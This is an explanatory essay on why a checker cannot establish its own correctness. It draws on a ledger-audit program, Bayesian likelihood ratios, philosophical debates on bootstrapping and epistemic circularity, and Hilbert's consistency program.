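# Self-verifying and self-referential audit systems: why a checker cannot be shown correct by applying itself

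## What does it mean for a checker to check itself?

A self-verifying system applies its own tests to itself. Proof-checking programs, accounting firms, government audit offices and AI models that grade other AI models all accept or reject things by a stated rule, and people rely on the results. Any of them can check itself, and it may well pass. How strongly passing supports the claim that the system is correct is a question for logic, software engineering, accounting and epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief).

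### A program that audits its own log

Suppose a firm keeps a ledger of payments and runs a program each night to check it against a list of rules: debits must equal credits, each payment must have a date and a payee, and any payment of $10,000 or more must have two approvals. For each entry, the program writes one line in an audit log with the entry's number, the rules applied and the result. The firm also has rules for the log. It must have exactly one line per entry, in order, and each result must follow from the payment rules. A director wants to know whether the log complies, so somebody runs the program on the log, and it prints "compliant".

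The program is a *checker*, meaning any procedure, program, person or body that accepts or rejects things by a stated standard. The *standard* is the set of rules or axioms by which the checker judges. A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways a detecting mechanism can fail: it can raise a false alarm, or it can give no signal when something has gone wrong. Only the second makes a checker unsound, so a program that rejected every ledger would be sound, even though the firm would have no use for it.

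Running the program on its own log is a *self-check*, a check whose verdict about a checker depends on that same checker working properly. It is still a self-check if an outside accountant runs the firm's program. But if the firm's own bookkeeper checks the log by hand against the rule book, that is not a self-check, because the bookkeeper could reach the right answer even if the program were broken.

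*Self-certification*, by contrast, is a party's own declaration to others that it meets a standard. When the director forwards the printout to the bank, the firm self-certifies. Electropedia, a technical dictionary, deprecates the term in its entry for *first-party attestation* because people may confuse it with attestation by certification bodies, but it remains the common term. In *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Merkel (2021) distinguishes the question of how anyone knows that a product performs from the question of who says so. A self-check helps answer the first question, while self-certification answers the second. A firm can therefore self-certify based on an outside accountant's work, and it can run self-checks without telling anybody.

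The printout is useful only if other things are already right. These include the program's code, the compiler that turned the code into machine instructions, the operating system that fetched the log file, the computer's memory, and the rules as somebody typed them in. Together they form the *trusted base*, the parts of a system that must be right for its verdicts to be right, and whose correctness the system does not itself establish. The term is modeled on one from computer security, where NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a security policy. As TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* points out, calling a part "trusted" means that the system's security depends on it, not that the part is secure.

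Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, gives much the same list for programs that check mathematics, and adds the software that displays the result, which people tend to forget. A checker works on an internal representation, while a person reads characters on a screen. Anyone who does not understand how the two correspond has no reason to believe what the screen shows, however good the checker is. In a self-check, the trusted base also includes the checker being examined.

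### What can be wrong with a checker

The program may fail to follow its standard. Suppose the programmer wrote "more than 10,000" where the rule has "10,000 or more", so that a payment of exactly $10,000 passes with a single approval. When the program checks its own log, it will repeat the faulty comparison, get the same wrong answer, and report no error for that entry. It can detect other implementation faults. If it skipped entry 613 because of an odd character, the ledger has 1,000 entries but the log has 999 lines, and the program will report the gap as long as its line counting works. A second run would probably also reveal a momentary hardware glitch that corrupted one result, since the glitch is unlikely to recur in the same way.

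According to Avižienis and colleagues, running the same computation several times on identical designs protects against physical faults, and repeating it can also deal with elusive design faults, which come and go. It does not help against solid design faults, which require a separate design. A self-check can therefore catch an implementation fault if the fault leaves a trace that a working part of the checker can read.

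The standard itself may be wrong. The firm's rule requires two approvals but doesn't require them to come from different people, so a clerk can approve a false invoice twice. The program follows the rule and the log accurately records what it did, so the verdict is "compliant" even though the firm has lost the money. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification didn't adequately describe what the system was for, and people may recognise an inadequate specification only from the damage it causes. They therefore distinguish *verification* (checking a system against given conditions) from *validation* (checking the specification). Rerunning the program is verification, because it compares the log with the rules. It can't validate the rules, because the program contains nothing to compare them with.

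The report may also be dishonest. A system administrator who has been stealing can delete the incriminating entries and their log lines, renumber the rest and rerun the check, or replace the program with one that always prints "compliant". CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, a US government security control, notes that people with privileged access to a system who are also the subject of its audits may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. This is one reason auditors value their independence. The philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to judge a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells the point, the man would say yes whether he was honest or not.

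The self-check can give the same verdict with the bad rule or the doctored report as it would if nothing were wrong. Sometimes it does catch the problem, because a bad rule conflicts with another rule so that no log can satisfy both, or a careless thief forgets to renumber the report. But it isn't guaranteed to catch either one.

### What the check is a check of

The question "Does the program work?" combines several claims that differ greatly in scope. One claim, about a single *output*, is that tonight's log complies with the rules. Another, about the *code*, is that the program accepts only what the rules allow, whatever ledger the firm gives it. A third, about the *standard*, is that the rules allow exactly what the firm ought to allow.

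The bookkeeper can settle the claim about tonight's log by hand in an afternoon or two. The claim about the code covers more ledgers than anyone could try. Avižienis and colleagues observe that exhaustive testing is generally impractical. One must instead test a sample of inputs or reason about the code without running it. The claim about the standard can be judged only against the firm's purposes, because there is no further rule book to consult.

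Verifying one target does not verify the next. Tonight's log may be correct even though the code has the faulty comparison, if no payment tonight was exactly $10,000. The code may have no bugs while the rule about approvals still has a gap. Much of the confusion about self-checking comes from treating a result about an output as a fact about the code, or a result about the code as a fact about the world.

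The gap between code and standard exists in mathematics too. Pollack imagines someone handing over a computer file as a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. A machine can check whether the file contains a derivation in the stated formal system, because that is a formal question. But whether the sentence at the end of the derivation means what mathematicians mean by Fermat's last theorem is an informal question, so a person has to read that sentence and the definitions behind it. Pollack allows that the gap might close in some distant future, when mathematicians state all their conjectures in already accepted formal definitions, but the purposes of firms show no sign of becoming formal in the same way. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, finds that the problem is neglected in practice. Errors can enter when a proof is put into formal terms, yet mathematicians had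 no accepted process for checking that this had been done correctly, and Adams proposes independent audits of formal proofs.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

The firm's rules are in English, so two people might read them differently. Logicians study standards that leave no room for this. A *formal theory* consists of a precisely defined language, a set of sentences in it called axioms, and rules of inference for getting new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. This requirement matters most for checking. A *formal proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check the list line by line, much as the firm's program checks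 the ledger.

The standard example is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a prime mark for "the next number after" (so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), and signs for addition and multiplication. Among its basic axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Here is a proof that one and one make two:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.
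2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the axiom x + 0 = x, with 0′ for x.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″, by putting 0′ for 0′ + 0 in line 1, as line 2 permits.

PA also has the axioms of *induction*. If 0 has some property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but recognising one is routine.

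A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a course text, gives three definitions that are equivalent in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics: the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation; it does not prove an absurdity; it leaves at least one sentence unproved. The third is as strong as the others because a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence. To see why, suppose a theory proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence.

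1. The theory proves A.
2. So it proves "A or B", because an "or" sentence needs only one true part.
3. It also proves not-A, which rules out the A in "A or B".
4. So it proves B.

An inconsistent classical theory proves every sentence in its language, which logicians call *explosion*. (Explosion does not hold in paraconsistent logics.) Even a flawless proof-checking program would therefore accept some proof of any such sentence.

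A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. For example, a theory could have the single axiom 0′ = 0, which says that the number after 0 is 0. This theory is consistent because its axiom would hold in a world that contained only 0, but it is not sound because the axiom is false of the whole numbers. Similarly, a ledger can balance even though it records payments that nobody made.

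### The strength of evidence

Few checks outside logic amount to proof, so one needs a measure of how much a result should count. The usual one is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that a checker is sound, and the result that it passes some test,

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if the checker is sound) ÷ P(pass, if the checker is not sound).

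The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. The odds after seeing the result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this form of the theorem the odds ratio rule.

Doctors use the same arithmetic. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, work through a study of smoking and obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 (28.4%) had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, compared with 2 of 144 patients without it (1.4%). The likelihood ratio for this smoking history is therefore 20.4, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 83 because only two patients without the disease had smoked that much. If a patient with this history has other signs that put the probability of disease at 10%, or odds of 0.11,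 multiplying by 20.4 gives odds of 2.27, or a probability of 69%.

Deeks and Altman note that in most circumstances doctors count a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A tidy log and the printout "compliant" have a ratio of 1 for someone wondering whether the program is in good order or is the thief's substitute, since both would print the same word. Each result of a test has its own ratio, so a failure can be strong evidence of a fault while a pass is only weak evidence against one. In the smoking study, very heavy smoking was good evidence for the disease, but having never smoked, or having smoked for less than a year, had a ratio of 0.76, which is weak evidence against it.

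### Two readings of "cannot be shown correct"

The claim that nobody can show a checker correct by applying it to itself may mean that no such proof exists. For a formal theory, the proof would be a list of lines that obeys the theory's rules and ends in a sentence stating that the theory is consistent. Whether such a list exists is a definite mathematical question, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that none exists for theories like PA if they are consistent. This result only rules out proofs within the theory itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, a sentence that one theory fails to prove is trivially provable in another theory that adds the sentence as an axiom. More importantly, mathematicians may have a good proof of a theory's consistency that uses methods from outside the theory.

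The claim may also mean that a proof of this kind, if one existed, would give no reason to believe its conclusion. As Schwarz explains, an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, including its own consistency. The probability that such a proof exists if the theory is inconsistent is therefore 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1, and the proof's existence alone cannot favour consistency.

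The weight of a self-check also depends on its audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of showing something: having a good argument from justified premises, and having an argument that one's audience will accept as sound. An argument for a source's reliability that takes its premises from that source might conceivably succeed in the first sense, though philosophers disagree about whether it does. It cannot persuade someone who doubts the source, because that person also doubts the premises. A director who already suspects the ledger program will also suspect anything it prints about itself.

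## How much does a passed self-check show?

Most people who run a self-check don't know how reliable the checker is, even if they don't suspect a fault. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver in this position, Roxanne, and philosophers have debated the case ever since.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is *reliable*, meaning that its readings are usually right, but she has no evidence about that either way. She cannot see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells the story day by day:

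1. On Day One, Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because of the reading, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts these together and infers that the gauge was correct on Day One.
4. On Day Two the gauge reads "¼". She believes that the tank is a quarter full, and infers that the gauge was correct again.
5. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

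Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Most agree that Roxanne has no better reason to trust the gauge on Day Ten than she had on Day One, even though each step of her reasoning looks respectable on its own. She reads a dial, makes a simple deduction, and generalises from a run of cases, as people do every day.

The likelihood ratio explains why. Roxanne compares the gauge with itself, so she will record a match whatever it reads. The probability of ten matches is therefore 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, and her odds should not change. Her record looks impressive because people confuse it with the one she would have if she had measured the fuel with an accurate dipstick every morning and found ten matches. If the gauge has five possible readings, as Barnett supposes, a gauge that picked among them at random would match the dipstick ten days in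 a row about once in ten million tries, while a gauge that was right 99.9% of the time would do so 99% of the time. Ten matches with the dipstick would therefore have given a likelihood ratio of nearly ten million.

In a real car, Roxanne would have learned something about her fuel gauge without trying. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that an ordinary driver sees the needle sink as she drives and rise when she fills the tank. To exclude this evidence, Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds some fuel each day before she looks, so that the readings have no pattern she could judge. Without the brother, the readings might have counted against the gauge, for instance if the needle had climbed during a long drive. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a kind of bootstrapping on similar grounds.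 It argues that calling a witness reliable only because he says so is dogmatic, but that a rich body of his testimony can be used critically to judge his reliability, because he has had many chances to contradict himself.

### Asking a stranger whether he is a knight

Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from *self-verification*, which means asking the source about itself. His example is Raymond, a visitor to an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and believes him when he says yes.

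Unlike Roxanne's procedure, Raymond's can give a failing result, because a fool will say no half the time. A yes is therefore some evidence that the stranger is a knight. Suppose the three types are equally common, with 200 of each among 600 strangers. All 200 knights say yes, and so do all 200 knaves, since the correct answer for a knave would be no. About 100 of the fools also say yes. Of the about 500 who say yes, 200 are knights, so a yes raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 0.33 to 0.4.

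Raymond is now a little more confident that the stranger is a knight, but the probability that the stranger is a knave has also risen to 0.4. As Barnett notes, the chance that the stranger will be right about anything else, such as the weather, is still one half (0.4 for the knights, who are always right, plus half of 0.2 for the fools). Raymond therefore still has no reason to trust the stranger's other claims.

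Asking again does not help much either. If fools choose each answer independently, ten yeses in a row practically rule out a fool, but the probability of a knight is still just under 0.5, because a knave would also have said yes ten times.

Raymond would do better to ask a question whose answer he already knows. If he asks whether two and two make four, and the stranger says yes, the stranger is not a knave. That leaves 200 knights and about 100 fools, so the probability that the stranger is a knight is 0.67. If Raymond then asks the stranger whether he is a knight and he says yes, the probability rises to 0.8, the same as if he had got a second sum right. So a self-check can be as informative as an outside test once something else has ruled out the systematic liars.

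Even on an island without knaves, a source's word about itself is worth less than its word about others. Barnett's visitor Carol knows that a source, A, is either a knight or a fool, with even odds, and that the same goes for another islander, B. When A says that B is a knight, Carol should put the probability that B is one at 3/4. When A says that he himself is a knight, she should put the probability at only 2/3:

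P(A is a knight, given that he says so) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

This is true even though A is exactly as accurate about himself as he is about B. A fool can be wrong about other people in either direction, calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool. But he can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight, so all the mistaken self-assessments are favourable. Barnett calls this selection bias. It does not depend on vanity, though vain sources would make it worse.

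### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

The same arithmetic applies to the program that checks a firm's ledger. Suppose the director gives even odds that the program is sound. Suppose also that a sound program always passes its own check, and an unsound one passes 98% of the time because most of its faults distort the check in the same way as the work. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. A pass should therefore raise the director's probability that the program is sound from 0.5 to about 0.505.

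Now suppose that an outside accountant tests the program on ledgers with planted errors, and that every sound program passes but only 10% of unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 10, which raises the probability that the program is sound from 0.5 to about 0.91. If runs of the self-check were independent, it would take 114 passes in a row to provide as much evidence as this one outside test. But a design fault recurs on every run, so later runs add almost nothing.

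A failed self-check is much stronger evidence than a pass. On these figures a sound program never fails, so a single failure reduces the probability that the program is sound to zero. In practice, sound programs raise false alarms. If a sound program fails its own check once in 1,000 runs and an unsound one fails 20 times in 1,000, a failure lowers the director's belief that the program is sound from 0.5 to about 0.05, while a pass raises it only to about 0.505.

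The result is so lopsided because belief before a test has to equal the average of the possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(sound) = P(pass) × P(sound, given a pass) + P(fail) × P(sound, given a failure).

With the original figures, this is 0.5 = 0.99 × 0.505 + 0.01 × 0, allowing for rounding. The director was already 99% sure that the program would pass, so she learns little when it does. She would learn far more from a failure, which would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.

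There is also a reason that does not depend on the figures. Someone who distrusts a checker can discount a passed self-check, but a reported fault is harder to discount. If the program reports a fault in its own log, either the log has a fault or the program has made a mistake in reporting one, so something needs repair in either case. Similarly, on Carol's island, only a fool could say he is not a knight, so a stranger who says it must be a fool.

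### Investigations that cannot lose

If a test cannot fail, P(fail) is zero, and the formula leaves belief exactly where it started. Titelbaum uses a similar idea to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure. The idea is that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it, and he finds versions of it in Robert Nozick, Karl Popper and Francis Bacon. Calling the proposition under investigation *p*, he defines a *no-lose investigation* by three conditions:

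1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing *p*.
2. She knows at the start that, at a particular later time, she will not have justification for believing that *p* is false.
3. She also knows at the start that, if *p* is true, she will have justification for believing it by that time.

In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a jester visiting from Italy, is a great ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. If Giacomo is a ladies' man, the tales must be true, and if he is not, he must invent convincing ones. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian nobles who know the truth are there to expose him. Giacomo talks all evening about broken hearts, and every tale is in fact true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd to say that the King has learned from this that Giacomo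 is a ladies' man, because the King has merely ordered someone to supply favourable evidence. He also imagines that the King is called away and later asks an earl whether there were plenty of tales, already knowing exactly what the earl will say. It would be strange if hearing the reply gave the King a justification that he had lacked that morning.

The ledger program's self-check differs a little from this because it would catch some faults, such as a skipped entry. But if a thief has replaced the program with one that always prints "compliant", the director, like the King, learns nothing from the result.

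Vogel offered an apparent counterexample to the principle. Whatever process leads people to believe that they are conscious can never return a negative result, yet people surely know that they are conscious. Titelbaum answers that there is no earlier time at which a person wonders whether they are conscious without already having justification to believe it, so the first condition isn't met and nobody becomes better informed by running the check.

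A one-sided search looks like a harder case. Suppose a mathematician checks the whole numbers one at a time for one with some unusual property. She may find one, but however long she goes without finding one, she will never have shown that there are none. Titelbaum excludes such searches because the mathematician can't name a particular time by which she is sure to have found the number if it exists. An empty search should still lower her confidence that the number exists, though only slightly. This possible loss of confidence can be much smaller than the possible gain from finding the number, but it can't be zero. For example, if she starts at even odds, and such a number, if it exists, has a 10% chance of turning up among the first thousand, then finding none there lowers her confidence from 0.5 to about 0.47.

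Titelbaum's exceptions include people who will lose their evidence along the way. In one of his examples, Luke plans to confront his father, Darth Vader, to find out whether there is still good in him. If there is, Luke will learn it, and if there isn't, Vader will kill him. Luke will never have evidence against his hope, but his survival would be evidence for it. So the requirement is that the inquiry could have come out otherwise, even if the inquirer would not have survived to learn the result.

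These cases do not refute the principle for anyone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Philosophers who reject it usually do so because of a theory of justification. Vogel aimed his example at *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell. On this theory, Roxanne ends up with a justified belief that her gauge is reliable if it is, but if it isn't, her belief is unjustified and she doesn't notice.

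Titelbaum shows that no-lose investigations are possible only for people who cannot always tell whether their beliefs are justified. Suppose an investigator could always tell when she lacked justification. If she ended up with none for *p*, she could reason that she would have had it if *p* were true, and conclude that *p* is false. But the second condition rules out her ever being justified in that conclusion, so she must end up with justification for *p* whatever happens. Since she can work this out beforehand, she has justification for *p* from the start, which contradicts the first condition. People who read "compliant" on a screen often cannot tell whether their belief is justified.

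### Sources nobody can do without

Roxanne could have checked her gauge with a dipstick. Some sources of belief have no such independent check, and these have produced most of the philosophical disagreement. Alston (1986), in a paper also called *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to check its record, but that takes more perception. If one person says there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another has to go and look. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. Even an ecology advanced enough to predict the goldfinch without anyone seeing it would rest on observations.

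More indirect arguments have the same difficulty. People's success in using perception to predict and control events, and the usual agreement between observers, suggest that perception is reliable. But people have to look to see whether a prediction came true, and listen to others to learn whether they agree. Alston calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are basic too. For example, induction has a good record of predicting the future, but concluding from this that it will continue to do so requires induction.

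Alston calls arguments of this kind *epistemically circular*. In a logically circular argument, the conclusion appears among the premises. Here the conclusion is that perception is reliable, and the premises are only about goldfinches and trees. But the person who uses the argument takes that reliability for granted in practice, by trusting what he sees.

Alston holds that a track-record argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of him if it looks to him as though there is one and he has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then he needs no prior justification for believing that perception is reliable. So he can be justified in believing each premise of the argument, and the argument can give him a justification for its conclusion that he did not have before.

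The main question is whether perceptual beliefs can be justified without first checking that perception is reliable. Alston argues that if such a check is required, there is no natural place to stop. Suppose looking at the tree is not enough without a justified belief that looking is reliable. Then looking together with that belief should not be enough either, without a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough simply by being met, and Alston sees no reason why it should not be the first one.

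He concedes that the argument is useless against a doubter and cannot provide what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person defends every premise he uses, and every premise of those defences. Anyone who tries this with perception soon has to use its reliability as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he went further and argued that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, one can use its track record to show that it is, so arguments of this type do not separate trustworthy sources from the rest.

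Bondy thinks that this defeats the justification as well. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings can all have perfect records when judged by their own results, so it is unreasonable to think that beliefs in a source's reliability are usually true when they rest on this kind of argument. Bondy adds that if there is already a good reason to trust the source, that reason provides all the justification and the circular argument adds none. A reliabilist might reply that eyesight and tea leaves are different methods, and that the failures of one are no reason to doubt the other. That reply is fair if one already knows which method is reliable, but people run self-checks because they don't know.

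Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, describe two women at a lake. Susan forms beliefs from her experience in the ordinary way. Whenever Sally has an experience of something, she believes that it isn't there and that she is in the Matrix having a misleading experience. She still acts as though it were there, so she gets along perfectly well. Susan uses a track-record argument to support her way of forming beliefs, then realises that Sally could use the same kind of argument to support hers. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for becoming less confident. But if her argument has justified her belief, and she knows it, losing confidence seems hypocritical. They take this conflict as a reason to doubt that circular arguments can justify their conclusions, at least when the disagreement is this deep.

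They also compare the problem with morality. Nobody has to defend their moral principles to everyone they meet, but a civil society needs people who can sometimes give others reasons that those others can recognise as reasons. A circular argument cannot provide such reasons when the source's reliability is in dispute.

Whether or not Alston's defence works for perception, it offers little to a firm with a ledger program. The program is not a basic source, because a bookkeeper can check its log by hand. His argument shows at most that a good program's record might justify trust in it, but the director wants to know whether her program is good.

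### Easy knowledge or none

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. He argued that such theories make knowledge too easy to get. McBride (2017) retells his example in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*. Cohen is in a furniture shop with his son, who wants a red table but worries that one that looks red may be white under red lights. Cohen could reply that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red, it is not a white table under red lights. The argument is valid, but the boy could still reasonably ask his father to check the lights.

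Cohen argues that bootstrapping reduces such theories to absurdity. Suppose someone who has no idea whether their colour vision is reliable decides to test it. If something looking red were enough to justify believing that it is red, this person could count every glance as a success and soon have an excellent score.

The obvious remedy for bootstrapping is to say that a source gives knowledge only to people who know it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they must know this first, because otherwise someone could claim to learn that the source is reliable at the same time as they gain knowledge from it. But then it is hard to see how anyone could get started. To know that a source is reliable, one must first know that some of the beliefs it produced are true. Checking those beliefs requires either the same source or another one, which one must already know to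 be reliable. Since people have only a limited number of sources, they will eventually return to one they have already used.

James Van Cleve put forward this dilemma in 2003, arguing that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. He accepts the circularity because he thinks the alternative is to know nothing. Wright (2011) notes in *Frictional Coherentism* that philosophers usually reserve the name "problem of easy knowledge" for the dilemma's bootstrapping side.

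One attempt to escape this circularity is to say that people are entitled to take perception and a few other sources for granted without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. The encyclopedia's objection is that this shows only that trusting them is practical, which a sceptic need not deny. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, tries a middle course. A small child who sees a red cube knows that it is there, though she has never thought about the reliability of her eyes, so requiring her to check them first would be too strict. Still, someone who could have gone to an optometrist should not be able to certify their own eyesight by using it. Altschul therefore distinguishes an *entitlement* to a belief, which even the child has, from a *justification*, which requires reasons that the believer can reach. He argues that being entitled to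 particular perceptual beliefs does not entitle someone to conclude that their perception was accurate.

Van Cleve tolerates circular arguments because rejecting them would lead to total scepticism. That dilemma does not arise when a checker can be tested in another way. A director who doesn't accept a program's check of itself can still trust her eyes and memory, and she need only pay a bookkeeper for an afternoon or two to check independently.

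### Harmless circles and harmful ones

In 2004, Michael Bergmann accepted some epistemically circular reasoning and rejected the rest, depending on whether the person doubts the source of their beliefs, or ought to. If someone has never had any reason to question their colour vision, they may come to know that it is reliable by relying on it, and the circle is *benign*. If they suspect that their colour vision is defective, or have suspended judgment about it, that doubt undermines their beliefs about the colours of things. They can't use those beliefs to remove the doubt, and the circle is *malignant*. Altschul reports Bergmann's view that people find all track-record arguments unsettling because they mistake a failure to win over doubters for a failure to justify belief.

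The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Roxanne's case is a difficulty for this account. Nobody, including Roxanne, doubts her gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and it still seems wrong that she could find out by watching the dial for ten days.

But audits are hardly ever free of doubt in Bergmann's sense. People commission them because a reasonable person would want to know whether the accounts are right before relying on them. Once the director has asked whether the program works, the program's own assessment of its record can no longer settle the question, even on a theory that is unusually tolerant of circular reasoning. Logicians have the same problem when a formal theory they suspect is inconsistent proves its own consistency.

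### Trusting a source on any matter at all

Barnett thinks that Roxanne went wrong on Day One, when she believed that the tank was full. She had no reason to think that the gauge was reliable, so she had no right to rely on it for the fuel level or anything else. Most of the discussion has instead looked for the mistake in her last step, when she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

His main argument is that it is hard to stop her at a later step. Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on Day One. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so she can hardly remain neutral about whether the reading was correct. The same holds on each of the other days. Ten days is too few for small risks of error to add up to much, as they do in a book whose author is justified in believing every sentence but still expects a mistake somewhere. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time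 has a 99% chance of reading correctly on all ten days, while a random one has almost no chance. So if Roxanne may believe that there were no errors, she can't sensibly doubt that the gauge is reliable. The only plausible place to stop her is therefore the first step, her belief that the tank is full on Day One.

The same reasoning applies to degrees of belief. Barnett's rule is that, when a person has no other evidence and no reason to expect a bias towards one answer, she should be as confident in what a source says as she was beforehand that it would be right. Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be perfect or to be right 95% of the time, so he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead he treats every reading as certain. After a hundred days he believes that he has seen a hundred correct readings, and he concludes that the barometer is perfect. This conclusion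 comes from his excess confidence in each reading. Had he stayed at 97.5%, he would have learned about the air pressure from the readings but would have learned nothing about the barometer's reliability.

Barnett's rule covers external sources such as gauges and other people. He suggests that a person may be entitled to rely on their own perception, memory and reasoning without vetting them first. If so, he sees no further objection to using these faculties to check themselves. This would avoid scepticism without allowing a fuel gauge to be checked against its own readings, but he only sketches the argument for treating the two kinds of source differently. A reader who sees no such difference still faces Van Cleve's choice.

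If Barnett's account is right, a director who has no grounds for believing the program's report on its own log has no grounds for believing last night's report on the payments either. People are often suspicious when a program certifies itself, yet accept its ordinary reports without question. Disregarding the self-check will not help the director if she still relies on the program's other reports. She needs independent evidence about the program, such as whether it catches planted errors or whether its results match a sample of entries that the bookkeeper has worked through by hand.

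That evidence also depends on sources that somebody has to trust. The bookkeeper relies on her eyes and her arithmetic, just as Alston's bird-watcher relies on his eyes to look at the photograph. But she does not use the program's faulty comparison rule, so her result could have contradicted the program's even if the program had kept passing its own check. She can make mistakes too, as long as she makes them in different cases from the program. If she finds that a payment of exactly $10,000 went through with one approval, the director learns something that the self-check would not have shown, however many times it ran.

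## Can a formal theory prove that it is consistent?

A bookkeeper can find a fault in a ledger program because she doesn't use the program to look for it. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to check all of classical mathematics in a similar way, by proving that the usual axioms never lead to a contradiction, using methods simpler and safer than the ones in question. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a theorem that ended this hope in its original form. The theorem is better known for the narrower result that a theory like Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

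### Hilbert's plan

Around 1900, mathematicians found that plausible reasoning about sets led to contradictions. Some critics, including L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, objected to arguments that treat infinite totalities as given. Hilbert wanted to keep those arguments and to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" (quoted in Zach, 2007, *Hilbert's program then and now*). His 1921 plan was to put mathematics into formal theories and then prove those theories consistent by what he called *finitary* means.

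Finitary reasoning concerns objects that we can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. Anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 makes the same row as 111 followed by 11. A formal proof is also a finite row of symbols, even if the symbols are meant to describe infinite sets, so whether any proof ends in 0 = 1 is a question about finite objects. A critic of infinite totalities could accept an answer that used only finitary reasoning. Hilbert also had to answer an older objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Henri Poincaré objected in 1906 that Hilbert's earlier sketch of a consistency proof used induction in a viciously circular way.

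*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) explains how a finitary consistency proof was meant to work. The easy case is arithmetic without the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", where a simple calculation settles whether a sentence is true. Every axiom is true, and the one rule of inference derives only true sentences from true sentences, so no proof can end in a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

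For full arithmetic, Hilbert replaced quantifiers with terms that stand for "the least number with property A, if there is one". If a proof of a simple equation contains one such term, his method replaces it with 0 throughout and calculates whether the axioms in the proof are still true. If one of them is false, the calculation has found a number with property A, and the method uses the least such number instead of 0. Every axiom in the proof is then a statement that anyone can verify by calculation, so the equation at the end must also be true.

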